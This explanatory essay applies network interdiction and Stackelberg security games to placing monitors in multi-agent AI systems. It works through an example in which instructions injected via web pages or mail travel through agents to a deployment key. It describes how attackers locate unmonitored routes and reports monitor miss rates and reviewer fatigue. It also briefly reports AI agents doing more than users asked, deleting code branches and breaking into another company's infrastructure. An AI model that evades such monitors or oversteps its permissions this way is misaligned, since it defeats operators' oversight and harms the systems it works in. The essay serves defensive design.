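# Where to place monitors in a network of AI agents: network interdiction and security games

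## The placement problem and the ideas it needs

Monitor placement is the problem of deciding which parts of a network to watch when watching all of it is impractical. Military planners have faced versions of this problem with railways, and police forces with airports. Operators of AI agents now face one too. Suppose a software company runs an agent system, in which several AI agents pass messages, share memory and call tools to complete tasks. One agent reads web pages and another reads incoming mail. Both report to a planner, which sends jobs to a coding agent that holds the key needed to put new code on the company's servers. Anyone can publish a page or send an email with instructions hidden in the text. If the agents pass those instructions along and obey them, a stranger's code reaches the company's customers. The company has another language model that can read messages and raise an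 alarm, but each check costs money and delays the work, so the company can inspect only some messages.

The two reading agents are entry points here, nodes where harmful content or behaviour can start. The deployment key is a target, something the company wants to protect. A monitor is a model, program or person that inspects an agent or a message and can raise an alarm or block, and the budget is the limit on monitoring, whether the company counts it in monitors, money, delay or reviewer time. The task is to choose the monitored points, within the budget, so that the worst harm still possible is as small as it can be. In symbols:

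*Among all sets M with c(M) ≤ B, choose the one that makes the largest h(r, M), over all routes r, as small as possible.*

M is the set of monitored points, c(M) is its cost, and B is the budget. A route r runs through the system from an entry point to a target, and h(r, M) is the expected harm if an attacker takes that route while the monitors are at M.

Judging a placement by its worst route is pessimistic. This suits an attacker who studies the system and picks the weakest way in, but it suits an honest mistake by the coding agent less well, because mistakes aren't aimed at gaps. An operator therefore first needs a threat model, which states who or what may cause harm, what it can do, what it knows and what it wants.

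An attack on a monitored network can succeed because of poor detection, a slow response or poor placement. Suppose hidden instructions in an email have reached the deployment key. If the message passed a monitor that did not flag it, the company needs a monitor with a higher detection probability (the chance of flagging an attack that passes), ideally without more false alarms (flags raised on harmless activity). If the monitor did flag the message, but the alarm sat in an inbox until morning while the coding agent carried on, the response failed. The placement is at fault only if the instructions travelled along a route with no monitor. Placement methods take the monitor's quality as a given number and usually assume that an alarm stops the attack, so an error in either carries over into their results.

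### Graphs, cuts and flows

A directed graph is a set of nodes with arrows between some of them. In an agent system, the nodes are agents, stores and tools, and each arrow is a channel through which one node passes content to another. The mail reader sends reports to the planner through one channel, and if the planner sends requests back, they go through a second channel in the other direction.

A path is a chain of arrows, each starting where the one before it ended, and a route is a path from an entry point to a target. The company has two routes. One starts at the web reader and the other at the mail reader, and both then go through the planner and the coding agent to the key.

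A cut is a set of channels or agents that includes at least one from every route. The channel from planner to coding agent is a cut on its own. But an engineer might well set up the mail reader to forward bug reports straight to the coding agent. The first channel would then no longer be a cut by itself, and the company would have to either watch the new channel too or move its monitor to the coding agent.

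Each channel has a capacity, the most it can carry in an hour. The maximum flow is the most that can travel from a source to a sink in an hour within those capacities. If channels of capacity 3 and 2 lead from the source into one agent, and that agent's only channel to the sink has capacity 4, the maximum flow is 4.

The smallest capacity of any cut in that small network is also 4. All flow must cross every cut, so no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut. In *Maximal Flow Through a Network*, Ford and Fulkerson proved the harder part, that some flow always reaches this limit. The maximum flow therefore equals the capacity of the smallest cut, a result called the max-flow min-cut theorem.

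A single malicious message can do harm, so the volume of traffic matters little to a defender. The theorem becomes useful when the number on each channel represents the effort needed to monitor it. The minimum cut is then the set of monitors that covers every route with the least total effort, and the maximum flow proves that no set requiring less effort would work. If every channel takes one unit of effort to monitor, three routes that share no channel need three monitors. Monitors on agents can be modeled the same way, by replacing each agent with two nodes joined by a single channel whose number is the effort needed to monitor that agent.

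If any source may send to any sink, one can treat all the sources as one and all the sinks as one, and the max-flow min-cut theorem holds. If each source may send only to its own sink, the theorem can fail. Ford and Fulkerson drew a small network in which the largest flow is 3, but the smallest capacity of any set of arcs that separates every source from its sink is 4. A company is in this second situation if it believes that mail endangers only its payment tool and web pages endanger only its deployment key. It can still look for a cheap set of monitors, but it can no longer rely on the flow to prove that the set is the cheapest.

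### Games and the value of moving first

When the budget is smaller than the minimum cut, every fixed placement of monitors leaves some route open. The outcome then depends on what the attacker knows and how the attacker chooses a route, which game theory studies.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose two channels lead to the key. The company can watch one with a perfect monitor, and an attacker picks one to use. The attacker loses a point to the company if caught and wins a point from it otherwise.

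A pure strategy is a single action, such as always watching the left channel. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to actions, such as tossing a coin before each run to decide which channel to watch. For monitors, a pure strategy is a fixed placement, with the same points watched in every run, and a mixed strategy is a randomised placement, which the operator draws again for each run.

A best response is the action that is best for a player, given what the other player does. If the company watches the left channel in seven runs out of ten, the attacker's best response is the right channel, where the monitor catches three attacks in ten.

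A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Here, each side chooses between its two options with equal probability. The monitor then catches half the attacks, and neither side can do better by changing its own odds.

In a zero-sum game, by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the most that one player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does, equals the least to which the opponent can hold that player. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) treats this amount, called the value of the game, as what sophisticated players should expect on average over repeated play. The company can therefore toss its coin without having to predict how the attacker will think.

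So far neither side has seen the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, and the other, the follower, sees that commitment before responding. If the monitor commits to a pure strategy in the two-channel example, the attacker sees which channel it watches and uses the other, so the monitor catches nothing. If it commits to a coin flip, the attacker learns the odds but not the outcome, and the monitor still catches half of the attacks. In zero-sum games generally, the leader does best by committing to the Nash equilibrium odds.

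Commitment starts to pay when the two players' interests are not exactly opposed. Conitzer uses this game, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out, so it plays Left and each gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, the follower prefers Right, and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better by committing to play Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51. Right is still slightly better for the follower, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of Up rises toward 0.5, this payoff approaches 2.5.

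The gain depends on two conditions that apply literally to an operator of monitors. First, the commitment must be binding. A leader who merely announces Down can gain an extra point by switching to Up, and the follower knows it. Second, the follower must know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. A leader who tosses the coin first and lets the follower see the result can never average more than 2. An agent that can read the monitoring schedule for the current run is in the same position as a follower who has seen the result.

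At exactly even odds, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right. The usual solution concept, strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, which gives the leader the full 2.5. If the follower goes Left instead, the leader gets 0.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that this fragility is normal. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a pure strategy or a mixed one at which some other best response by the follower would leave the leader worse off. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because options that are equal for the attacker are also equal for the defender.

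The usual remedy is to move slightly past the point where the follower is indifferent. Playing Down with probability 0.6 gives the leader 2.4, which is 0.1 below the ideal, and makes Right better for the follower by 0.2. That seems a sensible trade for a defender who can only guess at an attacker's payoffs. In *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, Zhu (2025) recommends Stackelberg models for defenders who deploy a configuration before the attacker acts, but considers the classical assumptions of full rationality, perfect knowledge and static payoffs increasingly untenable in cyber conflict.

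A security game is a Stackelberg game in which a defender spreads limited protection over targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side with and without protection, and protection must always help the defender and hurt the attacker. These games need not be zero-sum, because the attacker may care about an attack's cost or publicity value when the defender does not. As a result, the allocation that minimizes the attacker's best payoff can differ from the one that maximizes the defender's guaranteed payoff. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with one guard and three targets that the attacker values equally but the defender does not. The defender minimizes the attacker's best payoff by covering each target a third of the time, but maximizes its own guaranteed payoff by covering them 6/11,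 3/11 and 2/11 of the time.

Under the usual tie-breaking rule, a defender who commits to a mixed strategy that the attacker observes never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium, because she could always commit to her Nash strategy. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) analyses this advantage in full. But an attacker may strike without watching first, so the defender may not know whether to play her Stackelberg strategy, which assumes that the attacker observes her commitment, or her Nash strategy, which does not. Korzhyk and colleagues found that in many security games she doesn't need to know. If any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy, so she can play it whether or not the attacker is watching. The result no longer holds when the attacker can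 hit several targets at once, which is easy in agent systems because sending a thousand mails takes little more effort than sending one.

### Where the two traditions came from

Network interdiction means choosing limited changes to a network so that the best route or flow left to an adversary is as poor as possible. The subject began with bombing plans. Harris and Ross (1955), in *Fundamentals of a Method for Evaluating Rail Net Capacities*, a RAND study for the US Air Force that stayed classified until 1999, estimated that the rail network of the western Soviet Union and its satellites could carry at most 163,000 tons a day westward, and identified the bottleneck that set this limit. They objected to treating a network as a handful of through lines, because an air force could cut all of those lines and traffic might still get through by other routes. They also doubted that capacities stay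 fixed under attack. If a direct line carries 30 trains a day and a detour 10, cutting the direct line might push 15 to 18 trains onto the detour. Harris put the underlying flow problem to Ford and Fulkerson, and their theorem came out of it. Wollmer (1963), in *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network*, looked for the single link whose loss would hurt the enemy most. Wollmer's *Removing Arcs from a Network* (1964) extended this to any number of links, with road repairs and traffic accidents as the stated uses. The computer program in Wollmer's *An Interdiction Model for Sparsely Traveled Networks* (1968) came close to monitor placement, as it could position up to 25 forces on a network of 150 nodes. Kevin Wood's *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993) formulated the general contest between an enemy who maximises flow and an interdictor with limited resources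 as optimisation models. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, computed the whole trade-off between the cost of interdiction and the remaining flow, for planners who have not yet fixed a budget.

Security games descend from the economics of competing firms. In von Stackelberg's *Market Structure and Equilibrium*, published in German in 1934 and in English in 2011, one firm moves first and the others follow. In the standard textbook version, the leader commits to a quantity of output and can earn more than it would if all the firms chose at once. Some seventy years after the German edition, computer scientists replaced the leading firm with a police force and the quantity with a patrol schedule. Los Angeles International Airport used one such program, ARMOR, to randomise road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals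 used another, IRIS, to assign marshals to flights. These systems protect separate targets, whereas an attacker in an agent system has to travel. *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, motivated by drug smuggling through Latin America and the Caribbean, had already combined random inspection with a travelling adversary. In its model, an evader picks a path at random, an interdictor picks one link at random to inspect, and each link has its own known probability of detection.

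## Turning an agent system into a graph with numbers

Railway planners could start from a map. An operator of AI agents usually has to draw one, because the channels lie scattered across source code, configuration files and shared folders. The job has five steps:

1. List every agent, tool, shared store and outside input.
2. Draw a channel wherever content can pass from one of them to another.
3. Mark the entry points and the targets.
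4. Give each target a loss, the harm done if an attack reaches it.
5. Give each possible monitor a detection probability, a false-alarm rate and a cost.

### Nodes and channels

Source code is a good place to start the list. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads the code of agent systems and recovers their agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules, along with the connections between them. On a sample of 60 projects, it found a median of 17 nodes and 28 connections per project. One earlier tool found medians of 4 nodes and no connections, and another found 2.5 nodes and 2 connections. The earlier tools ignored the flow of data, and an operator who relied on them would have seen almost no channels to watch. A larger graph isn't necessarily more accurate, though, and some of the extra nodes are prompts, which the earlier tools mostly left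 out.

Messages and task handovers are the obvious channels. A tool usually needs two channels, one for the request and one for the result, because search results can carry instructions back to the agent that asked for them. Shared files and memory are easier to overlook. If the mail reader saves an attachment to a folder and the coding agent opens it the next day, content has passed between them without any message. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes a reference attack path in which one tool writes a file that later influences another tool that reads it. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

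Wang and colleagues represent a shared store as a separate node, with a channel in from each writer and a channel out to each reader. This keeps the graph small. Six agents that all read and write one memory need 12 channels, compared with 30 if each agent had a direct channel to every other. The graph also shows that a single monitor on the store would see everything that passes through the store.

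One step can follow another without a channel between them. *GRADE* (2026), which compares ways of drawing agents' work as a graph, separates the order in which steps ran from what each step relied on. If the coding agent always starts after the mail reader finishes but never receives anything from it, the log shows the two running in sequence, but there is no channel between them.

When in doubt, it is safer to draw the channel, because a missing channel may leave a route unmonitored with no sign of the gap in the computed placement, while an extra one may waste a monitor. Wang and colleagues include every connection that the code permits, since nobody can tell from the code alone which ones a language model will use. This caution seems to produce few false connections. Two of them checked 100 of their program's reports of routes from prompts to sensitive tools, and judged 73 to be real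 risks. Another 25 followed genuine connections but ended at a tool that could do little damage, such as a read-only database query. The connections were therefore right in 98 of the 100 reports, and most of the errors came from how targets were marked. The team also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report against them, and found nine missed risks, mostly where developers had written their own wrappers or attached tools while the system was running.

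A route in the graph may be unusable in practice, because a safeguard blocks it or the agent doesn't obey the attacker's instruction. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running attacks along candidate routes in five popular coding agents. For each agent, it mapped about 14 candidate routes and confirmed about nine vulnerabilities. An operator could run similar tests before removing a route from the graph. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because the next attacker may word the instruction better.

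Entry points are the places where an outsider can write, such as a web page, an inbox or the output of someone else's tool. If the threat model includes an agent that misbehaves by itself, that agent is also an entry point. The false reports in the *AgentFlow* audit suggest marking actions rather than tools as targets, because a file tool that is harmless when reading may do severe damage when deleting.

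The software company with the deployment key now has a slightly larger system. Its web reader (W) reports to the planner (P) and also passes documentation straight to the coding agent (C). Its mail reader (M) reports only to the planner. The planner sends jobs to the coding agent, and both of them can use the deployment key (K), the planner so that it can undo a bad release. The channels are W→P, M→P, W→C, P→C, P→K and C→K. Outside content enters at W and M, and five routes lead from there to the key:

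- W→P→K
- W→P→C→K
- W→C→K
- M→P→K
- M→P→C→K

### Agents or channels, declared or observed

The operator can monitor an agent or a channel, but most placement methods handle only one of the two. Node splitting turns an agent into a channel by replacing it with two joined nodes. The planner P becomes P-in and P-out, with the channels from W and M ending at P-in and those to C and K starting at P-out. Everything that passed through the planner must now cross the channel from P-in to P-out, so monitoring that channel is equivalent to monitoring the planner. The opposite conversion puts a dummy node X in the middle of a channel, so that W→P becomes W→X→P. A monitor on X then watches only that channel.

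A monitor on the planner covers four of the five routes, missing only W→C→K, whereas a monitor on the W→P channel covers two. A monitor that reads everything the planner receives might also detect two messages that look harmless separately but together form an instruction. But it has more to read, so it costs more to run and has more chances to raise a false alarm. A monitor on a channel can stop a single message while the planner continues to process the rest.

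The operator must also choose between the declared graph, which contains every channel that the configuration allows, and the observed graph, which contains only the channels that were used in real runs. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026), which ranks channels by experiment, counts a channel only if an agent uses its message before the system produces its result. This is sensible for measuring what ordinary work depends on, but risky against an attacker, because a channel that sat idle in a hundred test runs is still open and an injected instruction may cause an agent to use it.

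The declared graph is therefore the better source of routes when the threat model includes an attacker. Observed runs are better for estimating traffic, and so the cost of each monitor. They also reveal mistakes in the declared graph by showing channels that carry content but are missing from it. *GRADE* describes one system, SentinelAgent, that pairs a declared graph with an observed one. Neither graph represents channels that appear during a run, or harm that follows no route, very well.

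### Building the graph automatically

Security teams already extract graphs automatically from Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions in company networks. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) describes how defenders turn Active Directory records into an attack graph, whose arrows show how an intruder could get from one account or computer to another. The graph keeps changing as people log in and administrators make configuration errors, so defenders have to redraw it. They also can't remove some arrows, because the business needs the permissions behind them. Both points probably hold for agent systems too, which also lack a single directory that records all their permissions.

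Another option is to build the graph from the log of a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find a system's weaknesses. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called G-CTR. A language model reads the log, lists nodes and arrows, and marks some nodes as vulnerable. Ordinary software then ignores paths that loop, removes dead ends not marked as vulnerable and joins separate starting points to a single entry. In five real exercises, the models found 70–90% of the key nodes that human experts had found, taking 10–46 seconds per graph compared with the experts' 30–90 minutes.

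Those savings are useful, but a 70–90% match on nodes is weak evidence that the routes are right. A graph of the software company could contain all five nodes but omit the channel W→C, and with it a route to the key. The missing nodes matter too, since in two of the five exercises the expert marked two vulnerable nodes and every model marked only one. The models also produce a different graph each time they run, and the method caps each graph at 25 nodes, partly to limit invented nodes. Joining the starting points is harmless if any entry may threaten any target, but it loses the information about which input to distrust. A log records only what the testers tried.

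The numbers on G-CTR's arrows are effort scores, which combine the messages, text and money that the testing agent used to reach the next vulnerable node. By the formula, a score near 1 means little effort, although the paper also describes high scores as a sign of great effort. Either way, the score measures how hard the path was for one testing agent, so an operator can't use it as the chance that a monitor catches an attack.

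Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, asked language models to rebuild seven known attack graphs. The rebuilt graphs scored about 7.6 out of 10 for overall faithfulness when the models had a full description of the scenario, and 6.0 when they had only the names of the available defences. These scores are probably too high, because the prompts stated the exact number of nodes and arrows, and the four models that rebuilt the graphs also judged them.

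Other researchers rely on logical rules. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes ATAG, which extends MulVAL, an established attack-graph program, with rules for how agents interact and a database of language-model vulnerabilities. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) uses AI to write such rules and examines whether the resulting graphs contain valid paths. Fixed rules have the advantage of always producing the same graph for the same system. For now, though, automatic graphs look most useful as a check on the graph recovered from the code. An operator can investigate every channel that appears in only one of the two.

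### Loss, detection and reach

To estimate the loss for each target, the operator can start with what recovery would involve, such as the time needed to replace the deployment key, rebuild the servers and deal with affected customers. The operator can also use records of past incidents. Anthropic, for example, keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, with entries such as deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction. Operators can learn from a log like this what tends to go wrong, though perhaps not the worst that could happen. Only the ratios between losses affect the placement, so doubling every loss leaves the best placement unchanged, and with a single target the size of the loss makes no difference.

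The expected harm along a route is the loss at its end times the chance that every monitor on the way misses the attack:

*h(r, M) = L × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × …*

L is the loss, and each monitored channel on the route contributes one factor, where d is that monitor's detection probability. Malacaria and Zhang use the same kind of product. They also assume that an attacker always succeeds at an undefended step, which is pessimistic. Multiplying the probabilities is optimistic because it treats the monitors' misses as independent, but two monitors built on the same language model may well miss the same attacks.

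Detection probabilities are hard to estimate. Malacaria and Zhang accept that nobody can observe the true effectiveness of a security control, so they convert expert ratings into numbers. An attacker has a 0.1 chance of passing a control that experts rate as highly effective with high confidence, and a 0.9 chance if both effectiveness and confidence are low. They cite earlier work in which using ranges instead of single numbers gave similar rankings of risk. This gives an operator some reason to trust the numbers for comparing placements, but less reason to trust them as estimates of the actual risk.

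For an AI monitor, the operator can at least run tests on known attacks, but the result depends heavily on the test. Anthropic has a classifier that approves or blocks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than the user wanted, according to company figures summarised by the blog gu-log (2026). With only 52 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the second miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, in which the classifier's miss rate was 81%. These three miss rates correspond to values of d of about 0.94, 0.83 and 0.19.

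A detection probability therefore applies to a particular monitor facing a particular kind of attack. The operator should take it from the test that most resembles the threat model, and favour the low end of the plausible range if the attacker can search for the monitor's weaknesses. The operator should also compute the placement at both ends of that range. If the same channels rank highest both times, the uncertainty has little effect on the placement.

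One more quantity can cause confusion, because a channel can be dangerous in two senses. Li and colleagues distinguish the damage done if harmful content crosses a channel, which they call criticality, from how easily an attacker can make that happen, which they call exposure. They built a customer-service system and replaced the messages on one channel at a time with plausible falsehoods, to see how often a correct decision became a wrong one. They then sorted the channels into four tiers of exposure:

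| What feeds the channel | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| The agent that talks to customers | To be a customer |
| The agent that reads customer records | To change records that users control |
| The agent that reads company policy | To change a curated knowledge base |
| Internal agents such as the supervisor | To take over an agent or intercept its messages |

Corrupting internal channels often did the most damage. In a system arranged as a ring, attacks on these channels succeeded about 70% of the time, but few attackers could reach them. Attacks on the channels that draw on customers' words and records succeeded 5–18% of the time. Attacks through records did more damage than attacks through customers' words, because the other agents took database reports as fact and were more sceptical of customers.

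A model built on routes accounts for exposure through the choice of entry points. If the attacker can only send mail, M is the only entry point, and a channel deep inside the system matters only if a route from M crosses it. If the attacker might take over the planner, P is also an entry point. An operator who has chosen entry points this way should not also mark down internal channels for being hard to reach, because that would count the same difficulty twice.

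### Cost, false alarms and reviewer time

The simplest way to measure the work of monitoring a system is to count its channels. Gregory and colleagues do this in a study of information-flow control, in which software labels sensitive data and restricts where it can go. If every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 two-way channels and 20 agents have 190, so the number of channels grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. In a ring, 20 agents have only 20 channels. In Gregory and colleagues' simulations, which did not involve language models, systems with more agents spread sensitive labels to a smaller share of tool calls but had more channels to monitor.

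Counting channels is a reasonable way to estimate monitoring costs when comparing designs, but it is too crude for placing monitors within one design because it assigns the same cost to a channel that carries one message a day and one that carries thousands. Multiplying the number of messages by the price of a check gives a better estimate, and the operator can get the message count from logs and the price from bills. If users are waiting, the delay added by checks needs a separate figure.

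False alarms are another drawback of adding monitors, and they add up quickly. If 20 monitors each flag 1% of harmless runs, independently of one another, the chance that none flags a given harmless run is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of harmless runs get flagged. If all the monitors made the same mistakes, the figure would be only 1%, and if no two ever flagged the same run, it would be 20%. It also matters whether a rate applies to a run or to a single action. gu-log gives the false-alarm rate of Anthropic's full classifier as 0.4% of actions. At that rate, if errors are independent, a run of 100 harmless actions has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm.

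If a monitor blocks what it flags, false alarms disrupt legitimate work. Li and colleagues used a detector that replaced suspicious messages with a neutral placeholder. When they extended the detector from a fifth of the channels to all of them, accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 93.3% to 90.9%.

If a person checks each alarm instead, the scarce resource is that person's time. Let N be the number of harmless runs per day, F the share of them flagged, t the minutes needed to check an alarm, and T the minutes that reviewers have. The operator then has a second budget:

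*N × F × t ≤ T*

With 1,000 runs a day and five minutes per alarm, the 20 monitors produce about 182 false alarms, which take 15 hours to review. A single reviewer working eight hours a day could keep up with only ten such monitors, however little the monitors cost to run. To include this limit in an optimisation, the operator can add up the false-alarm rates of the chosen monitors. The sum slightly overstates the share of flagged runs (20% instead of 18% here), so the limit is slightly stricter than necessary.

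If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false, even with a good monitor. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language-model judge that caught 95.4% of misbehaving runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In its test set, where 8.1% of runs misbehaved, about 60% of the judge's alarms were correct. If only one run in a thousand misbehaved, the same judge would raise about 59 false alarms for each true one.

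Reviewers become less reliable under this load. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a study comparing the company's classifier with 1,053 paid testers. According to the developer site Hyrax, the testers stopped a dangerous command 13.6% of the time and the classifier 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, but the decline within a session fits what others describe. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that a workflow with five agents can turn one decision into five approval requests, and that an attacker can slip in a dangerous action while reviewers are busy. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also treats reviewers as limited and prone to fatigue. Extra false alarms therefore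 use up reviewers' time and lower their detection probability.

Operators can often reduce false alarms by accepting more missed detections, or the reverse. In gu-log's summary, the first stage of Anthropic's classifier had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions, while the full classifier had a false alarm rate of 0.4% and missed 17%. An operator can enter two such settings as alternative monitors for the same channel, each with its own error rates, and let the optimisation pick one.

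*Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that the share of traffic a monitor blocks in live use is not its false-alarm rate, because some of the blocks may be correct. To measure the false-alarm rate, somebody has to judge a sample of traffic independently. To measure misses, the sample must include traffic that the monitor let through, and it must be large if attacks are rare.

### The example with its numbers

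Suppose that in the software company's system, a monitor on P→K detects an attack with probability 0.9, because the planner uses the key only to undo releases and any other use stands out. A monitor on C→K has to judge new code, which is harder, so its detection probability is 0.6. For each of the other four channels, the probability is 0.5. The company can't monitor the links through which outside content enters W and M. Each monitor costs one unit. Losing the key counts as a harm of 1, so the expected harm along a route equals the chance that an attack gets through.

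If the company could afford all six monitors, and their misses were independent, the chances would be:

| Route | Chance that an attack gets through |
|---|---|
| W→P→K | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| W→P→C→K | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 |
| W→C→K | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| M→P→K | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| M→P→C→K | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10 |

Even then, an attacker who chose W→C→K would reach the key one time in five. No placement of these monitors on a smaller budget can reduce the attacker's chance on the worst route below 0.2.

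## Fixed monitors that the attacker can see

The simplest way to use a monitoring budget is to install monitors on some channels and leave them there. An attacker can often work out where they are, for example by sending test messages and seeing which ones get through. Network interdiction models make the worst-case assumption that the attacker knows the graph, the position of every monitor and its detection probability, and takes the best remaining route. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) make the same assumption for pipelines and power grids in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, because a defender who has planned for a fully informed attacker can do no worse if the real one knows less. In their exercises, public sources often contained everything an attacker would need to know.

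### Perfect monitors

If every monitor catches every attack that passes it, the fewest monitors that cover every attack path are those placed on the channels of a minimum cut, which standard maximum-flow software can find quickly even in a large graph. In the software company's system, the minimum cut consists of P→K and C→K. One monitor can't be enough, because the paths W→P→K and W→C→K share no channel.

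The best set of edges to monitor depends on what each monitor costs. If a monitor on C→K costs three units, because each check requires reading code, this cut costs four units. The company could then cover every route for three units by monitoring P→K, P→C and W→C instead.

Installing slightly fewer monitors than the minimum cut requires can provide no protection. If the minimum cut needs ten monitors and the company installs nine, the attacker takes a route that is still open and reaches the key with certainty, as if there were no monitors. The same threshold applies to imperfect monitors, since a route without monitors is open however good the monitors elsewhere are. Random placement would make the threshold less sharp.

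### Turning chances into lengths

With imperfect monitors, the attacker's chance of passing a route unseen is the product of (1 − d) over its monitored channels. Optimisation software handles sums much better than products, and logarithms turn one into the other:

*−ln[(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂)] = −ln(1 − d₁) − ln(1 − d₂)*

A monitored channel therefore gets a length of −ln(1 − d), and an unmonitored channel gets a length of zero. The longer the route, the smaller the chance of passing it unseen, so the attacker's best route is the shortest one. In the example, the lengths are:

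| Channel | Detection probability | Length if monitored |
|---|---|---|
| W→P, M→P, W→C, P→C | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| C→K | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| P→K | 0.9 | 2.30 |

The path W→C→K has length 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61 when both of its channels have monitors. The attacker's chance on this path is e^(−1.61), or 0.2, which is the same as 0.5 × 0.4.

In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this transformation for sensors that guard corridors and other physical links. They add an artificial starting node with a zero-length link to every entry point. One run of Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores a graph outward from its start in order of distance, finds the attacker's best route to every target without listing every possible route. A link with a perfect monitor would have infinite length, so they delete it before the run.

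Lengths can also reflect how often an agent ignores malicious instructions and how much each target matters. If the coding agent ignores 30% of the malicious instructions that reach it from the planner, P→C has a length of −ln(0.7), or 0.36, even without a monitor. If some targets matter less than others, the operator can connect every target to a common end point with an extra link of length −ln(L / Lmax), where L is the loss at that target and Lmax is the largest loss. The shortest route to the end point is then the one with the greatest expected loss.

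Lin and colleagues limit the chance that at least one sensor raises a false alarm. If false alarms are independent, taking logarithms turns this limit into a sum too. The values of −ln(1 − f) for the chosen monitors must add up to at most −ln(1 − F), where f is one monitor's false-alarm rate and F is the largest acceptable share of harmless runs flagged. This is exact, whereas requiring the rates themselves to add up to at most F is slightly too strict.

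### From two levels to one

The placement problem has two levels. The defender places monitors to make the shortest route as long as possible, and the attacker then takes that route. Linear-programming duality replaces the attacker's minimisation with an equivalent maximisation, which gives the single objective that standard optimisation software requires.

The attacker chooses a route after the monitors are in place. Let x(i, j) be 1 if there is a monitor on the channel from i to j, and 0 otherwise. E is an artificial entry node, with links of zero length to W and M that nobody can monitor. The attacker sends one unit of flow from E to K and minimizes its total length, which is the sum of each channel's length times the flow that crosses it. At every node in between, the flow out must equal the flow in. Splitting the unit between several routes never gives a smaller total than sending all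 of it along the shortest one, so the minimum total equals the length of the shortest route.

This is a linear program, which means that its objective and its constraints are all weighted sums. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first and one constraint for each variable. Here the dual gives each node a number π, and each channel limits how far the number can rise between its two ends:

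*π(j) − π(i) ≤ −ln(1 − d(i, j)) · x(i, j)*

When we add these inequalities along any route from E to K, the π values of the nodes in between cancel, leaving π(K) − π(E) on the left and the length of the route on the right. So π(K) − π(E) can't exceed the length of the shortest route. Setting each π to the node's distance from E satisfies every inequality and reaches this limit, so the largest possible value of π(K) − π(E) is the length of the shortest route.

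The defender already wants to maximise that length, so the two maximisations merge into one program:

*Maximise π(K) − π(E), subject to:*

- *π(j) − π(i) ≤ −ln(1 − d(i, j)) · x(i, j) for every channel i→j*
- *the total of c(i, j) · x(i, j) is at most B*
- *every x(i, j) is 0 or 1*

Here c(i, j) is the cost of a monitor on the channel i→j, and B is the budget. For the two free links out of E, the right-hand side of the first constraint is zero. Suppose the company monitors P→K, C→K, W→C and P→C. The best values of π are then 0 at E, W, M and P, 0.69 at C, and 1.61 at K. The constraint for P→K would allow a value of 2.30 at K, but the constraint for C→K limits it to 0.69 + 0.92 = 1.61.

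In *Shortest-Path Network Interdiction*, Israeli and Wood (2002) study the general problem, in which an interdictor destroys or lengthens arcs to make the shortest path as long as possible. On a road network, length could be travel time, and each attack could add a delay. A monitor lengthens a channel in the same sense.

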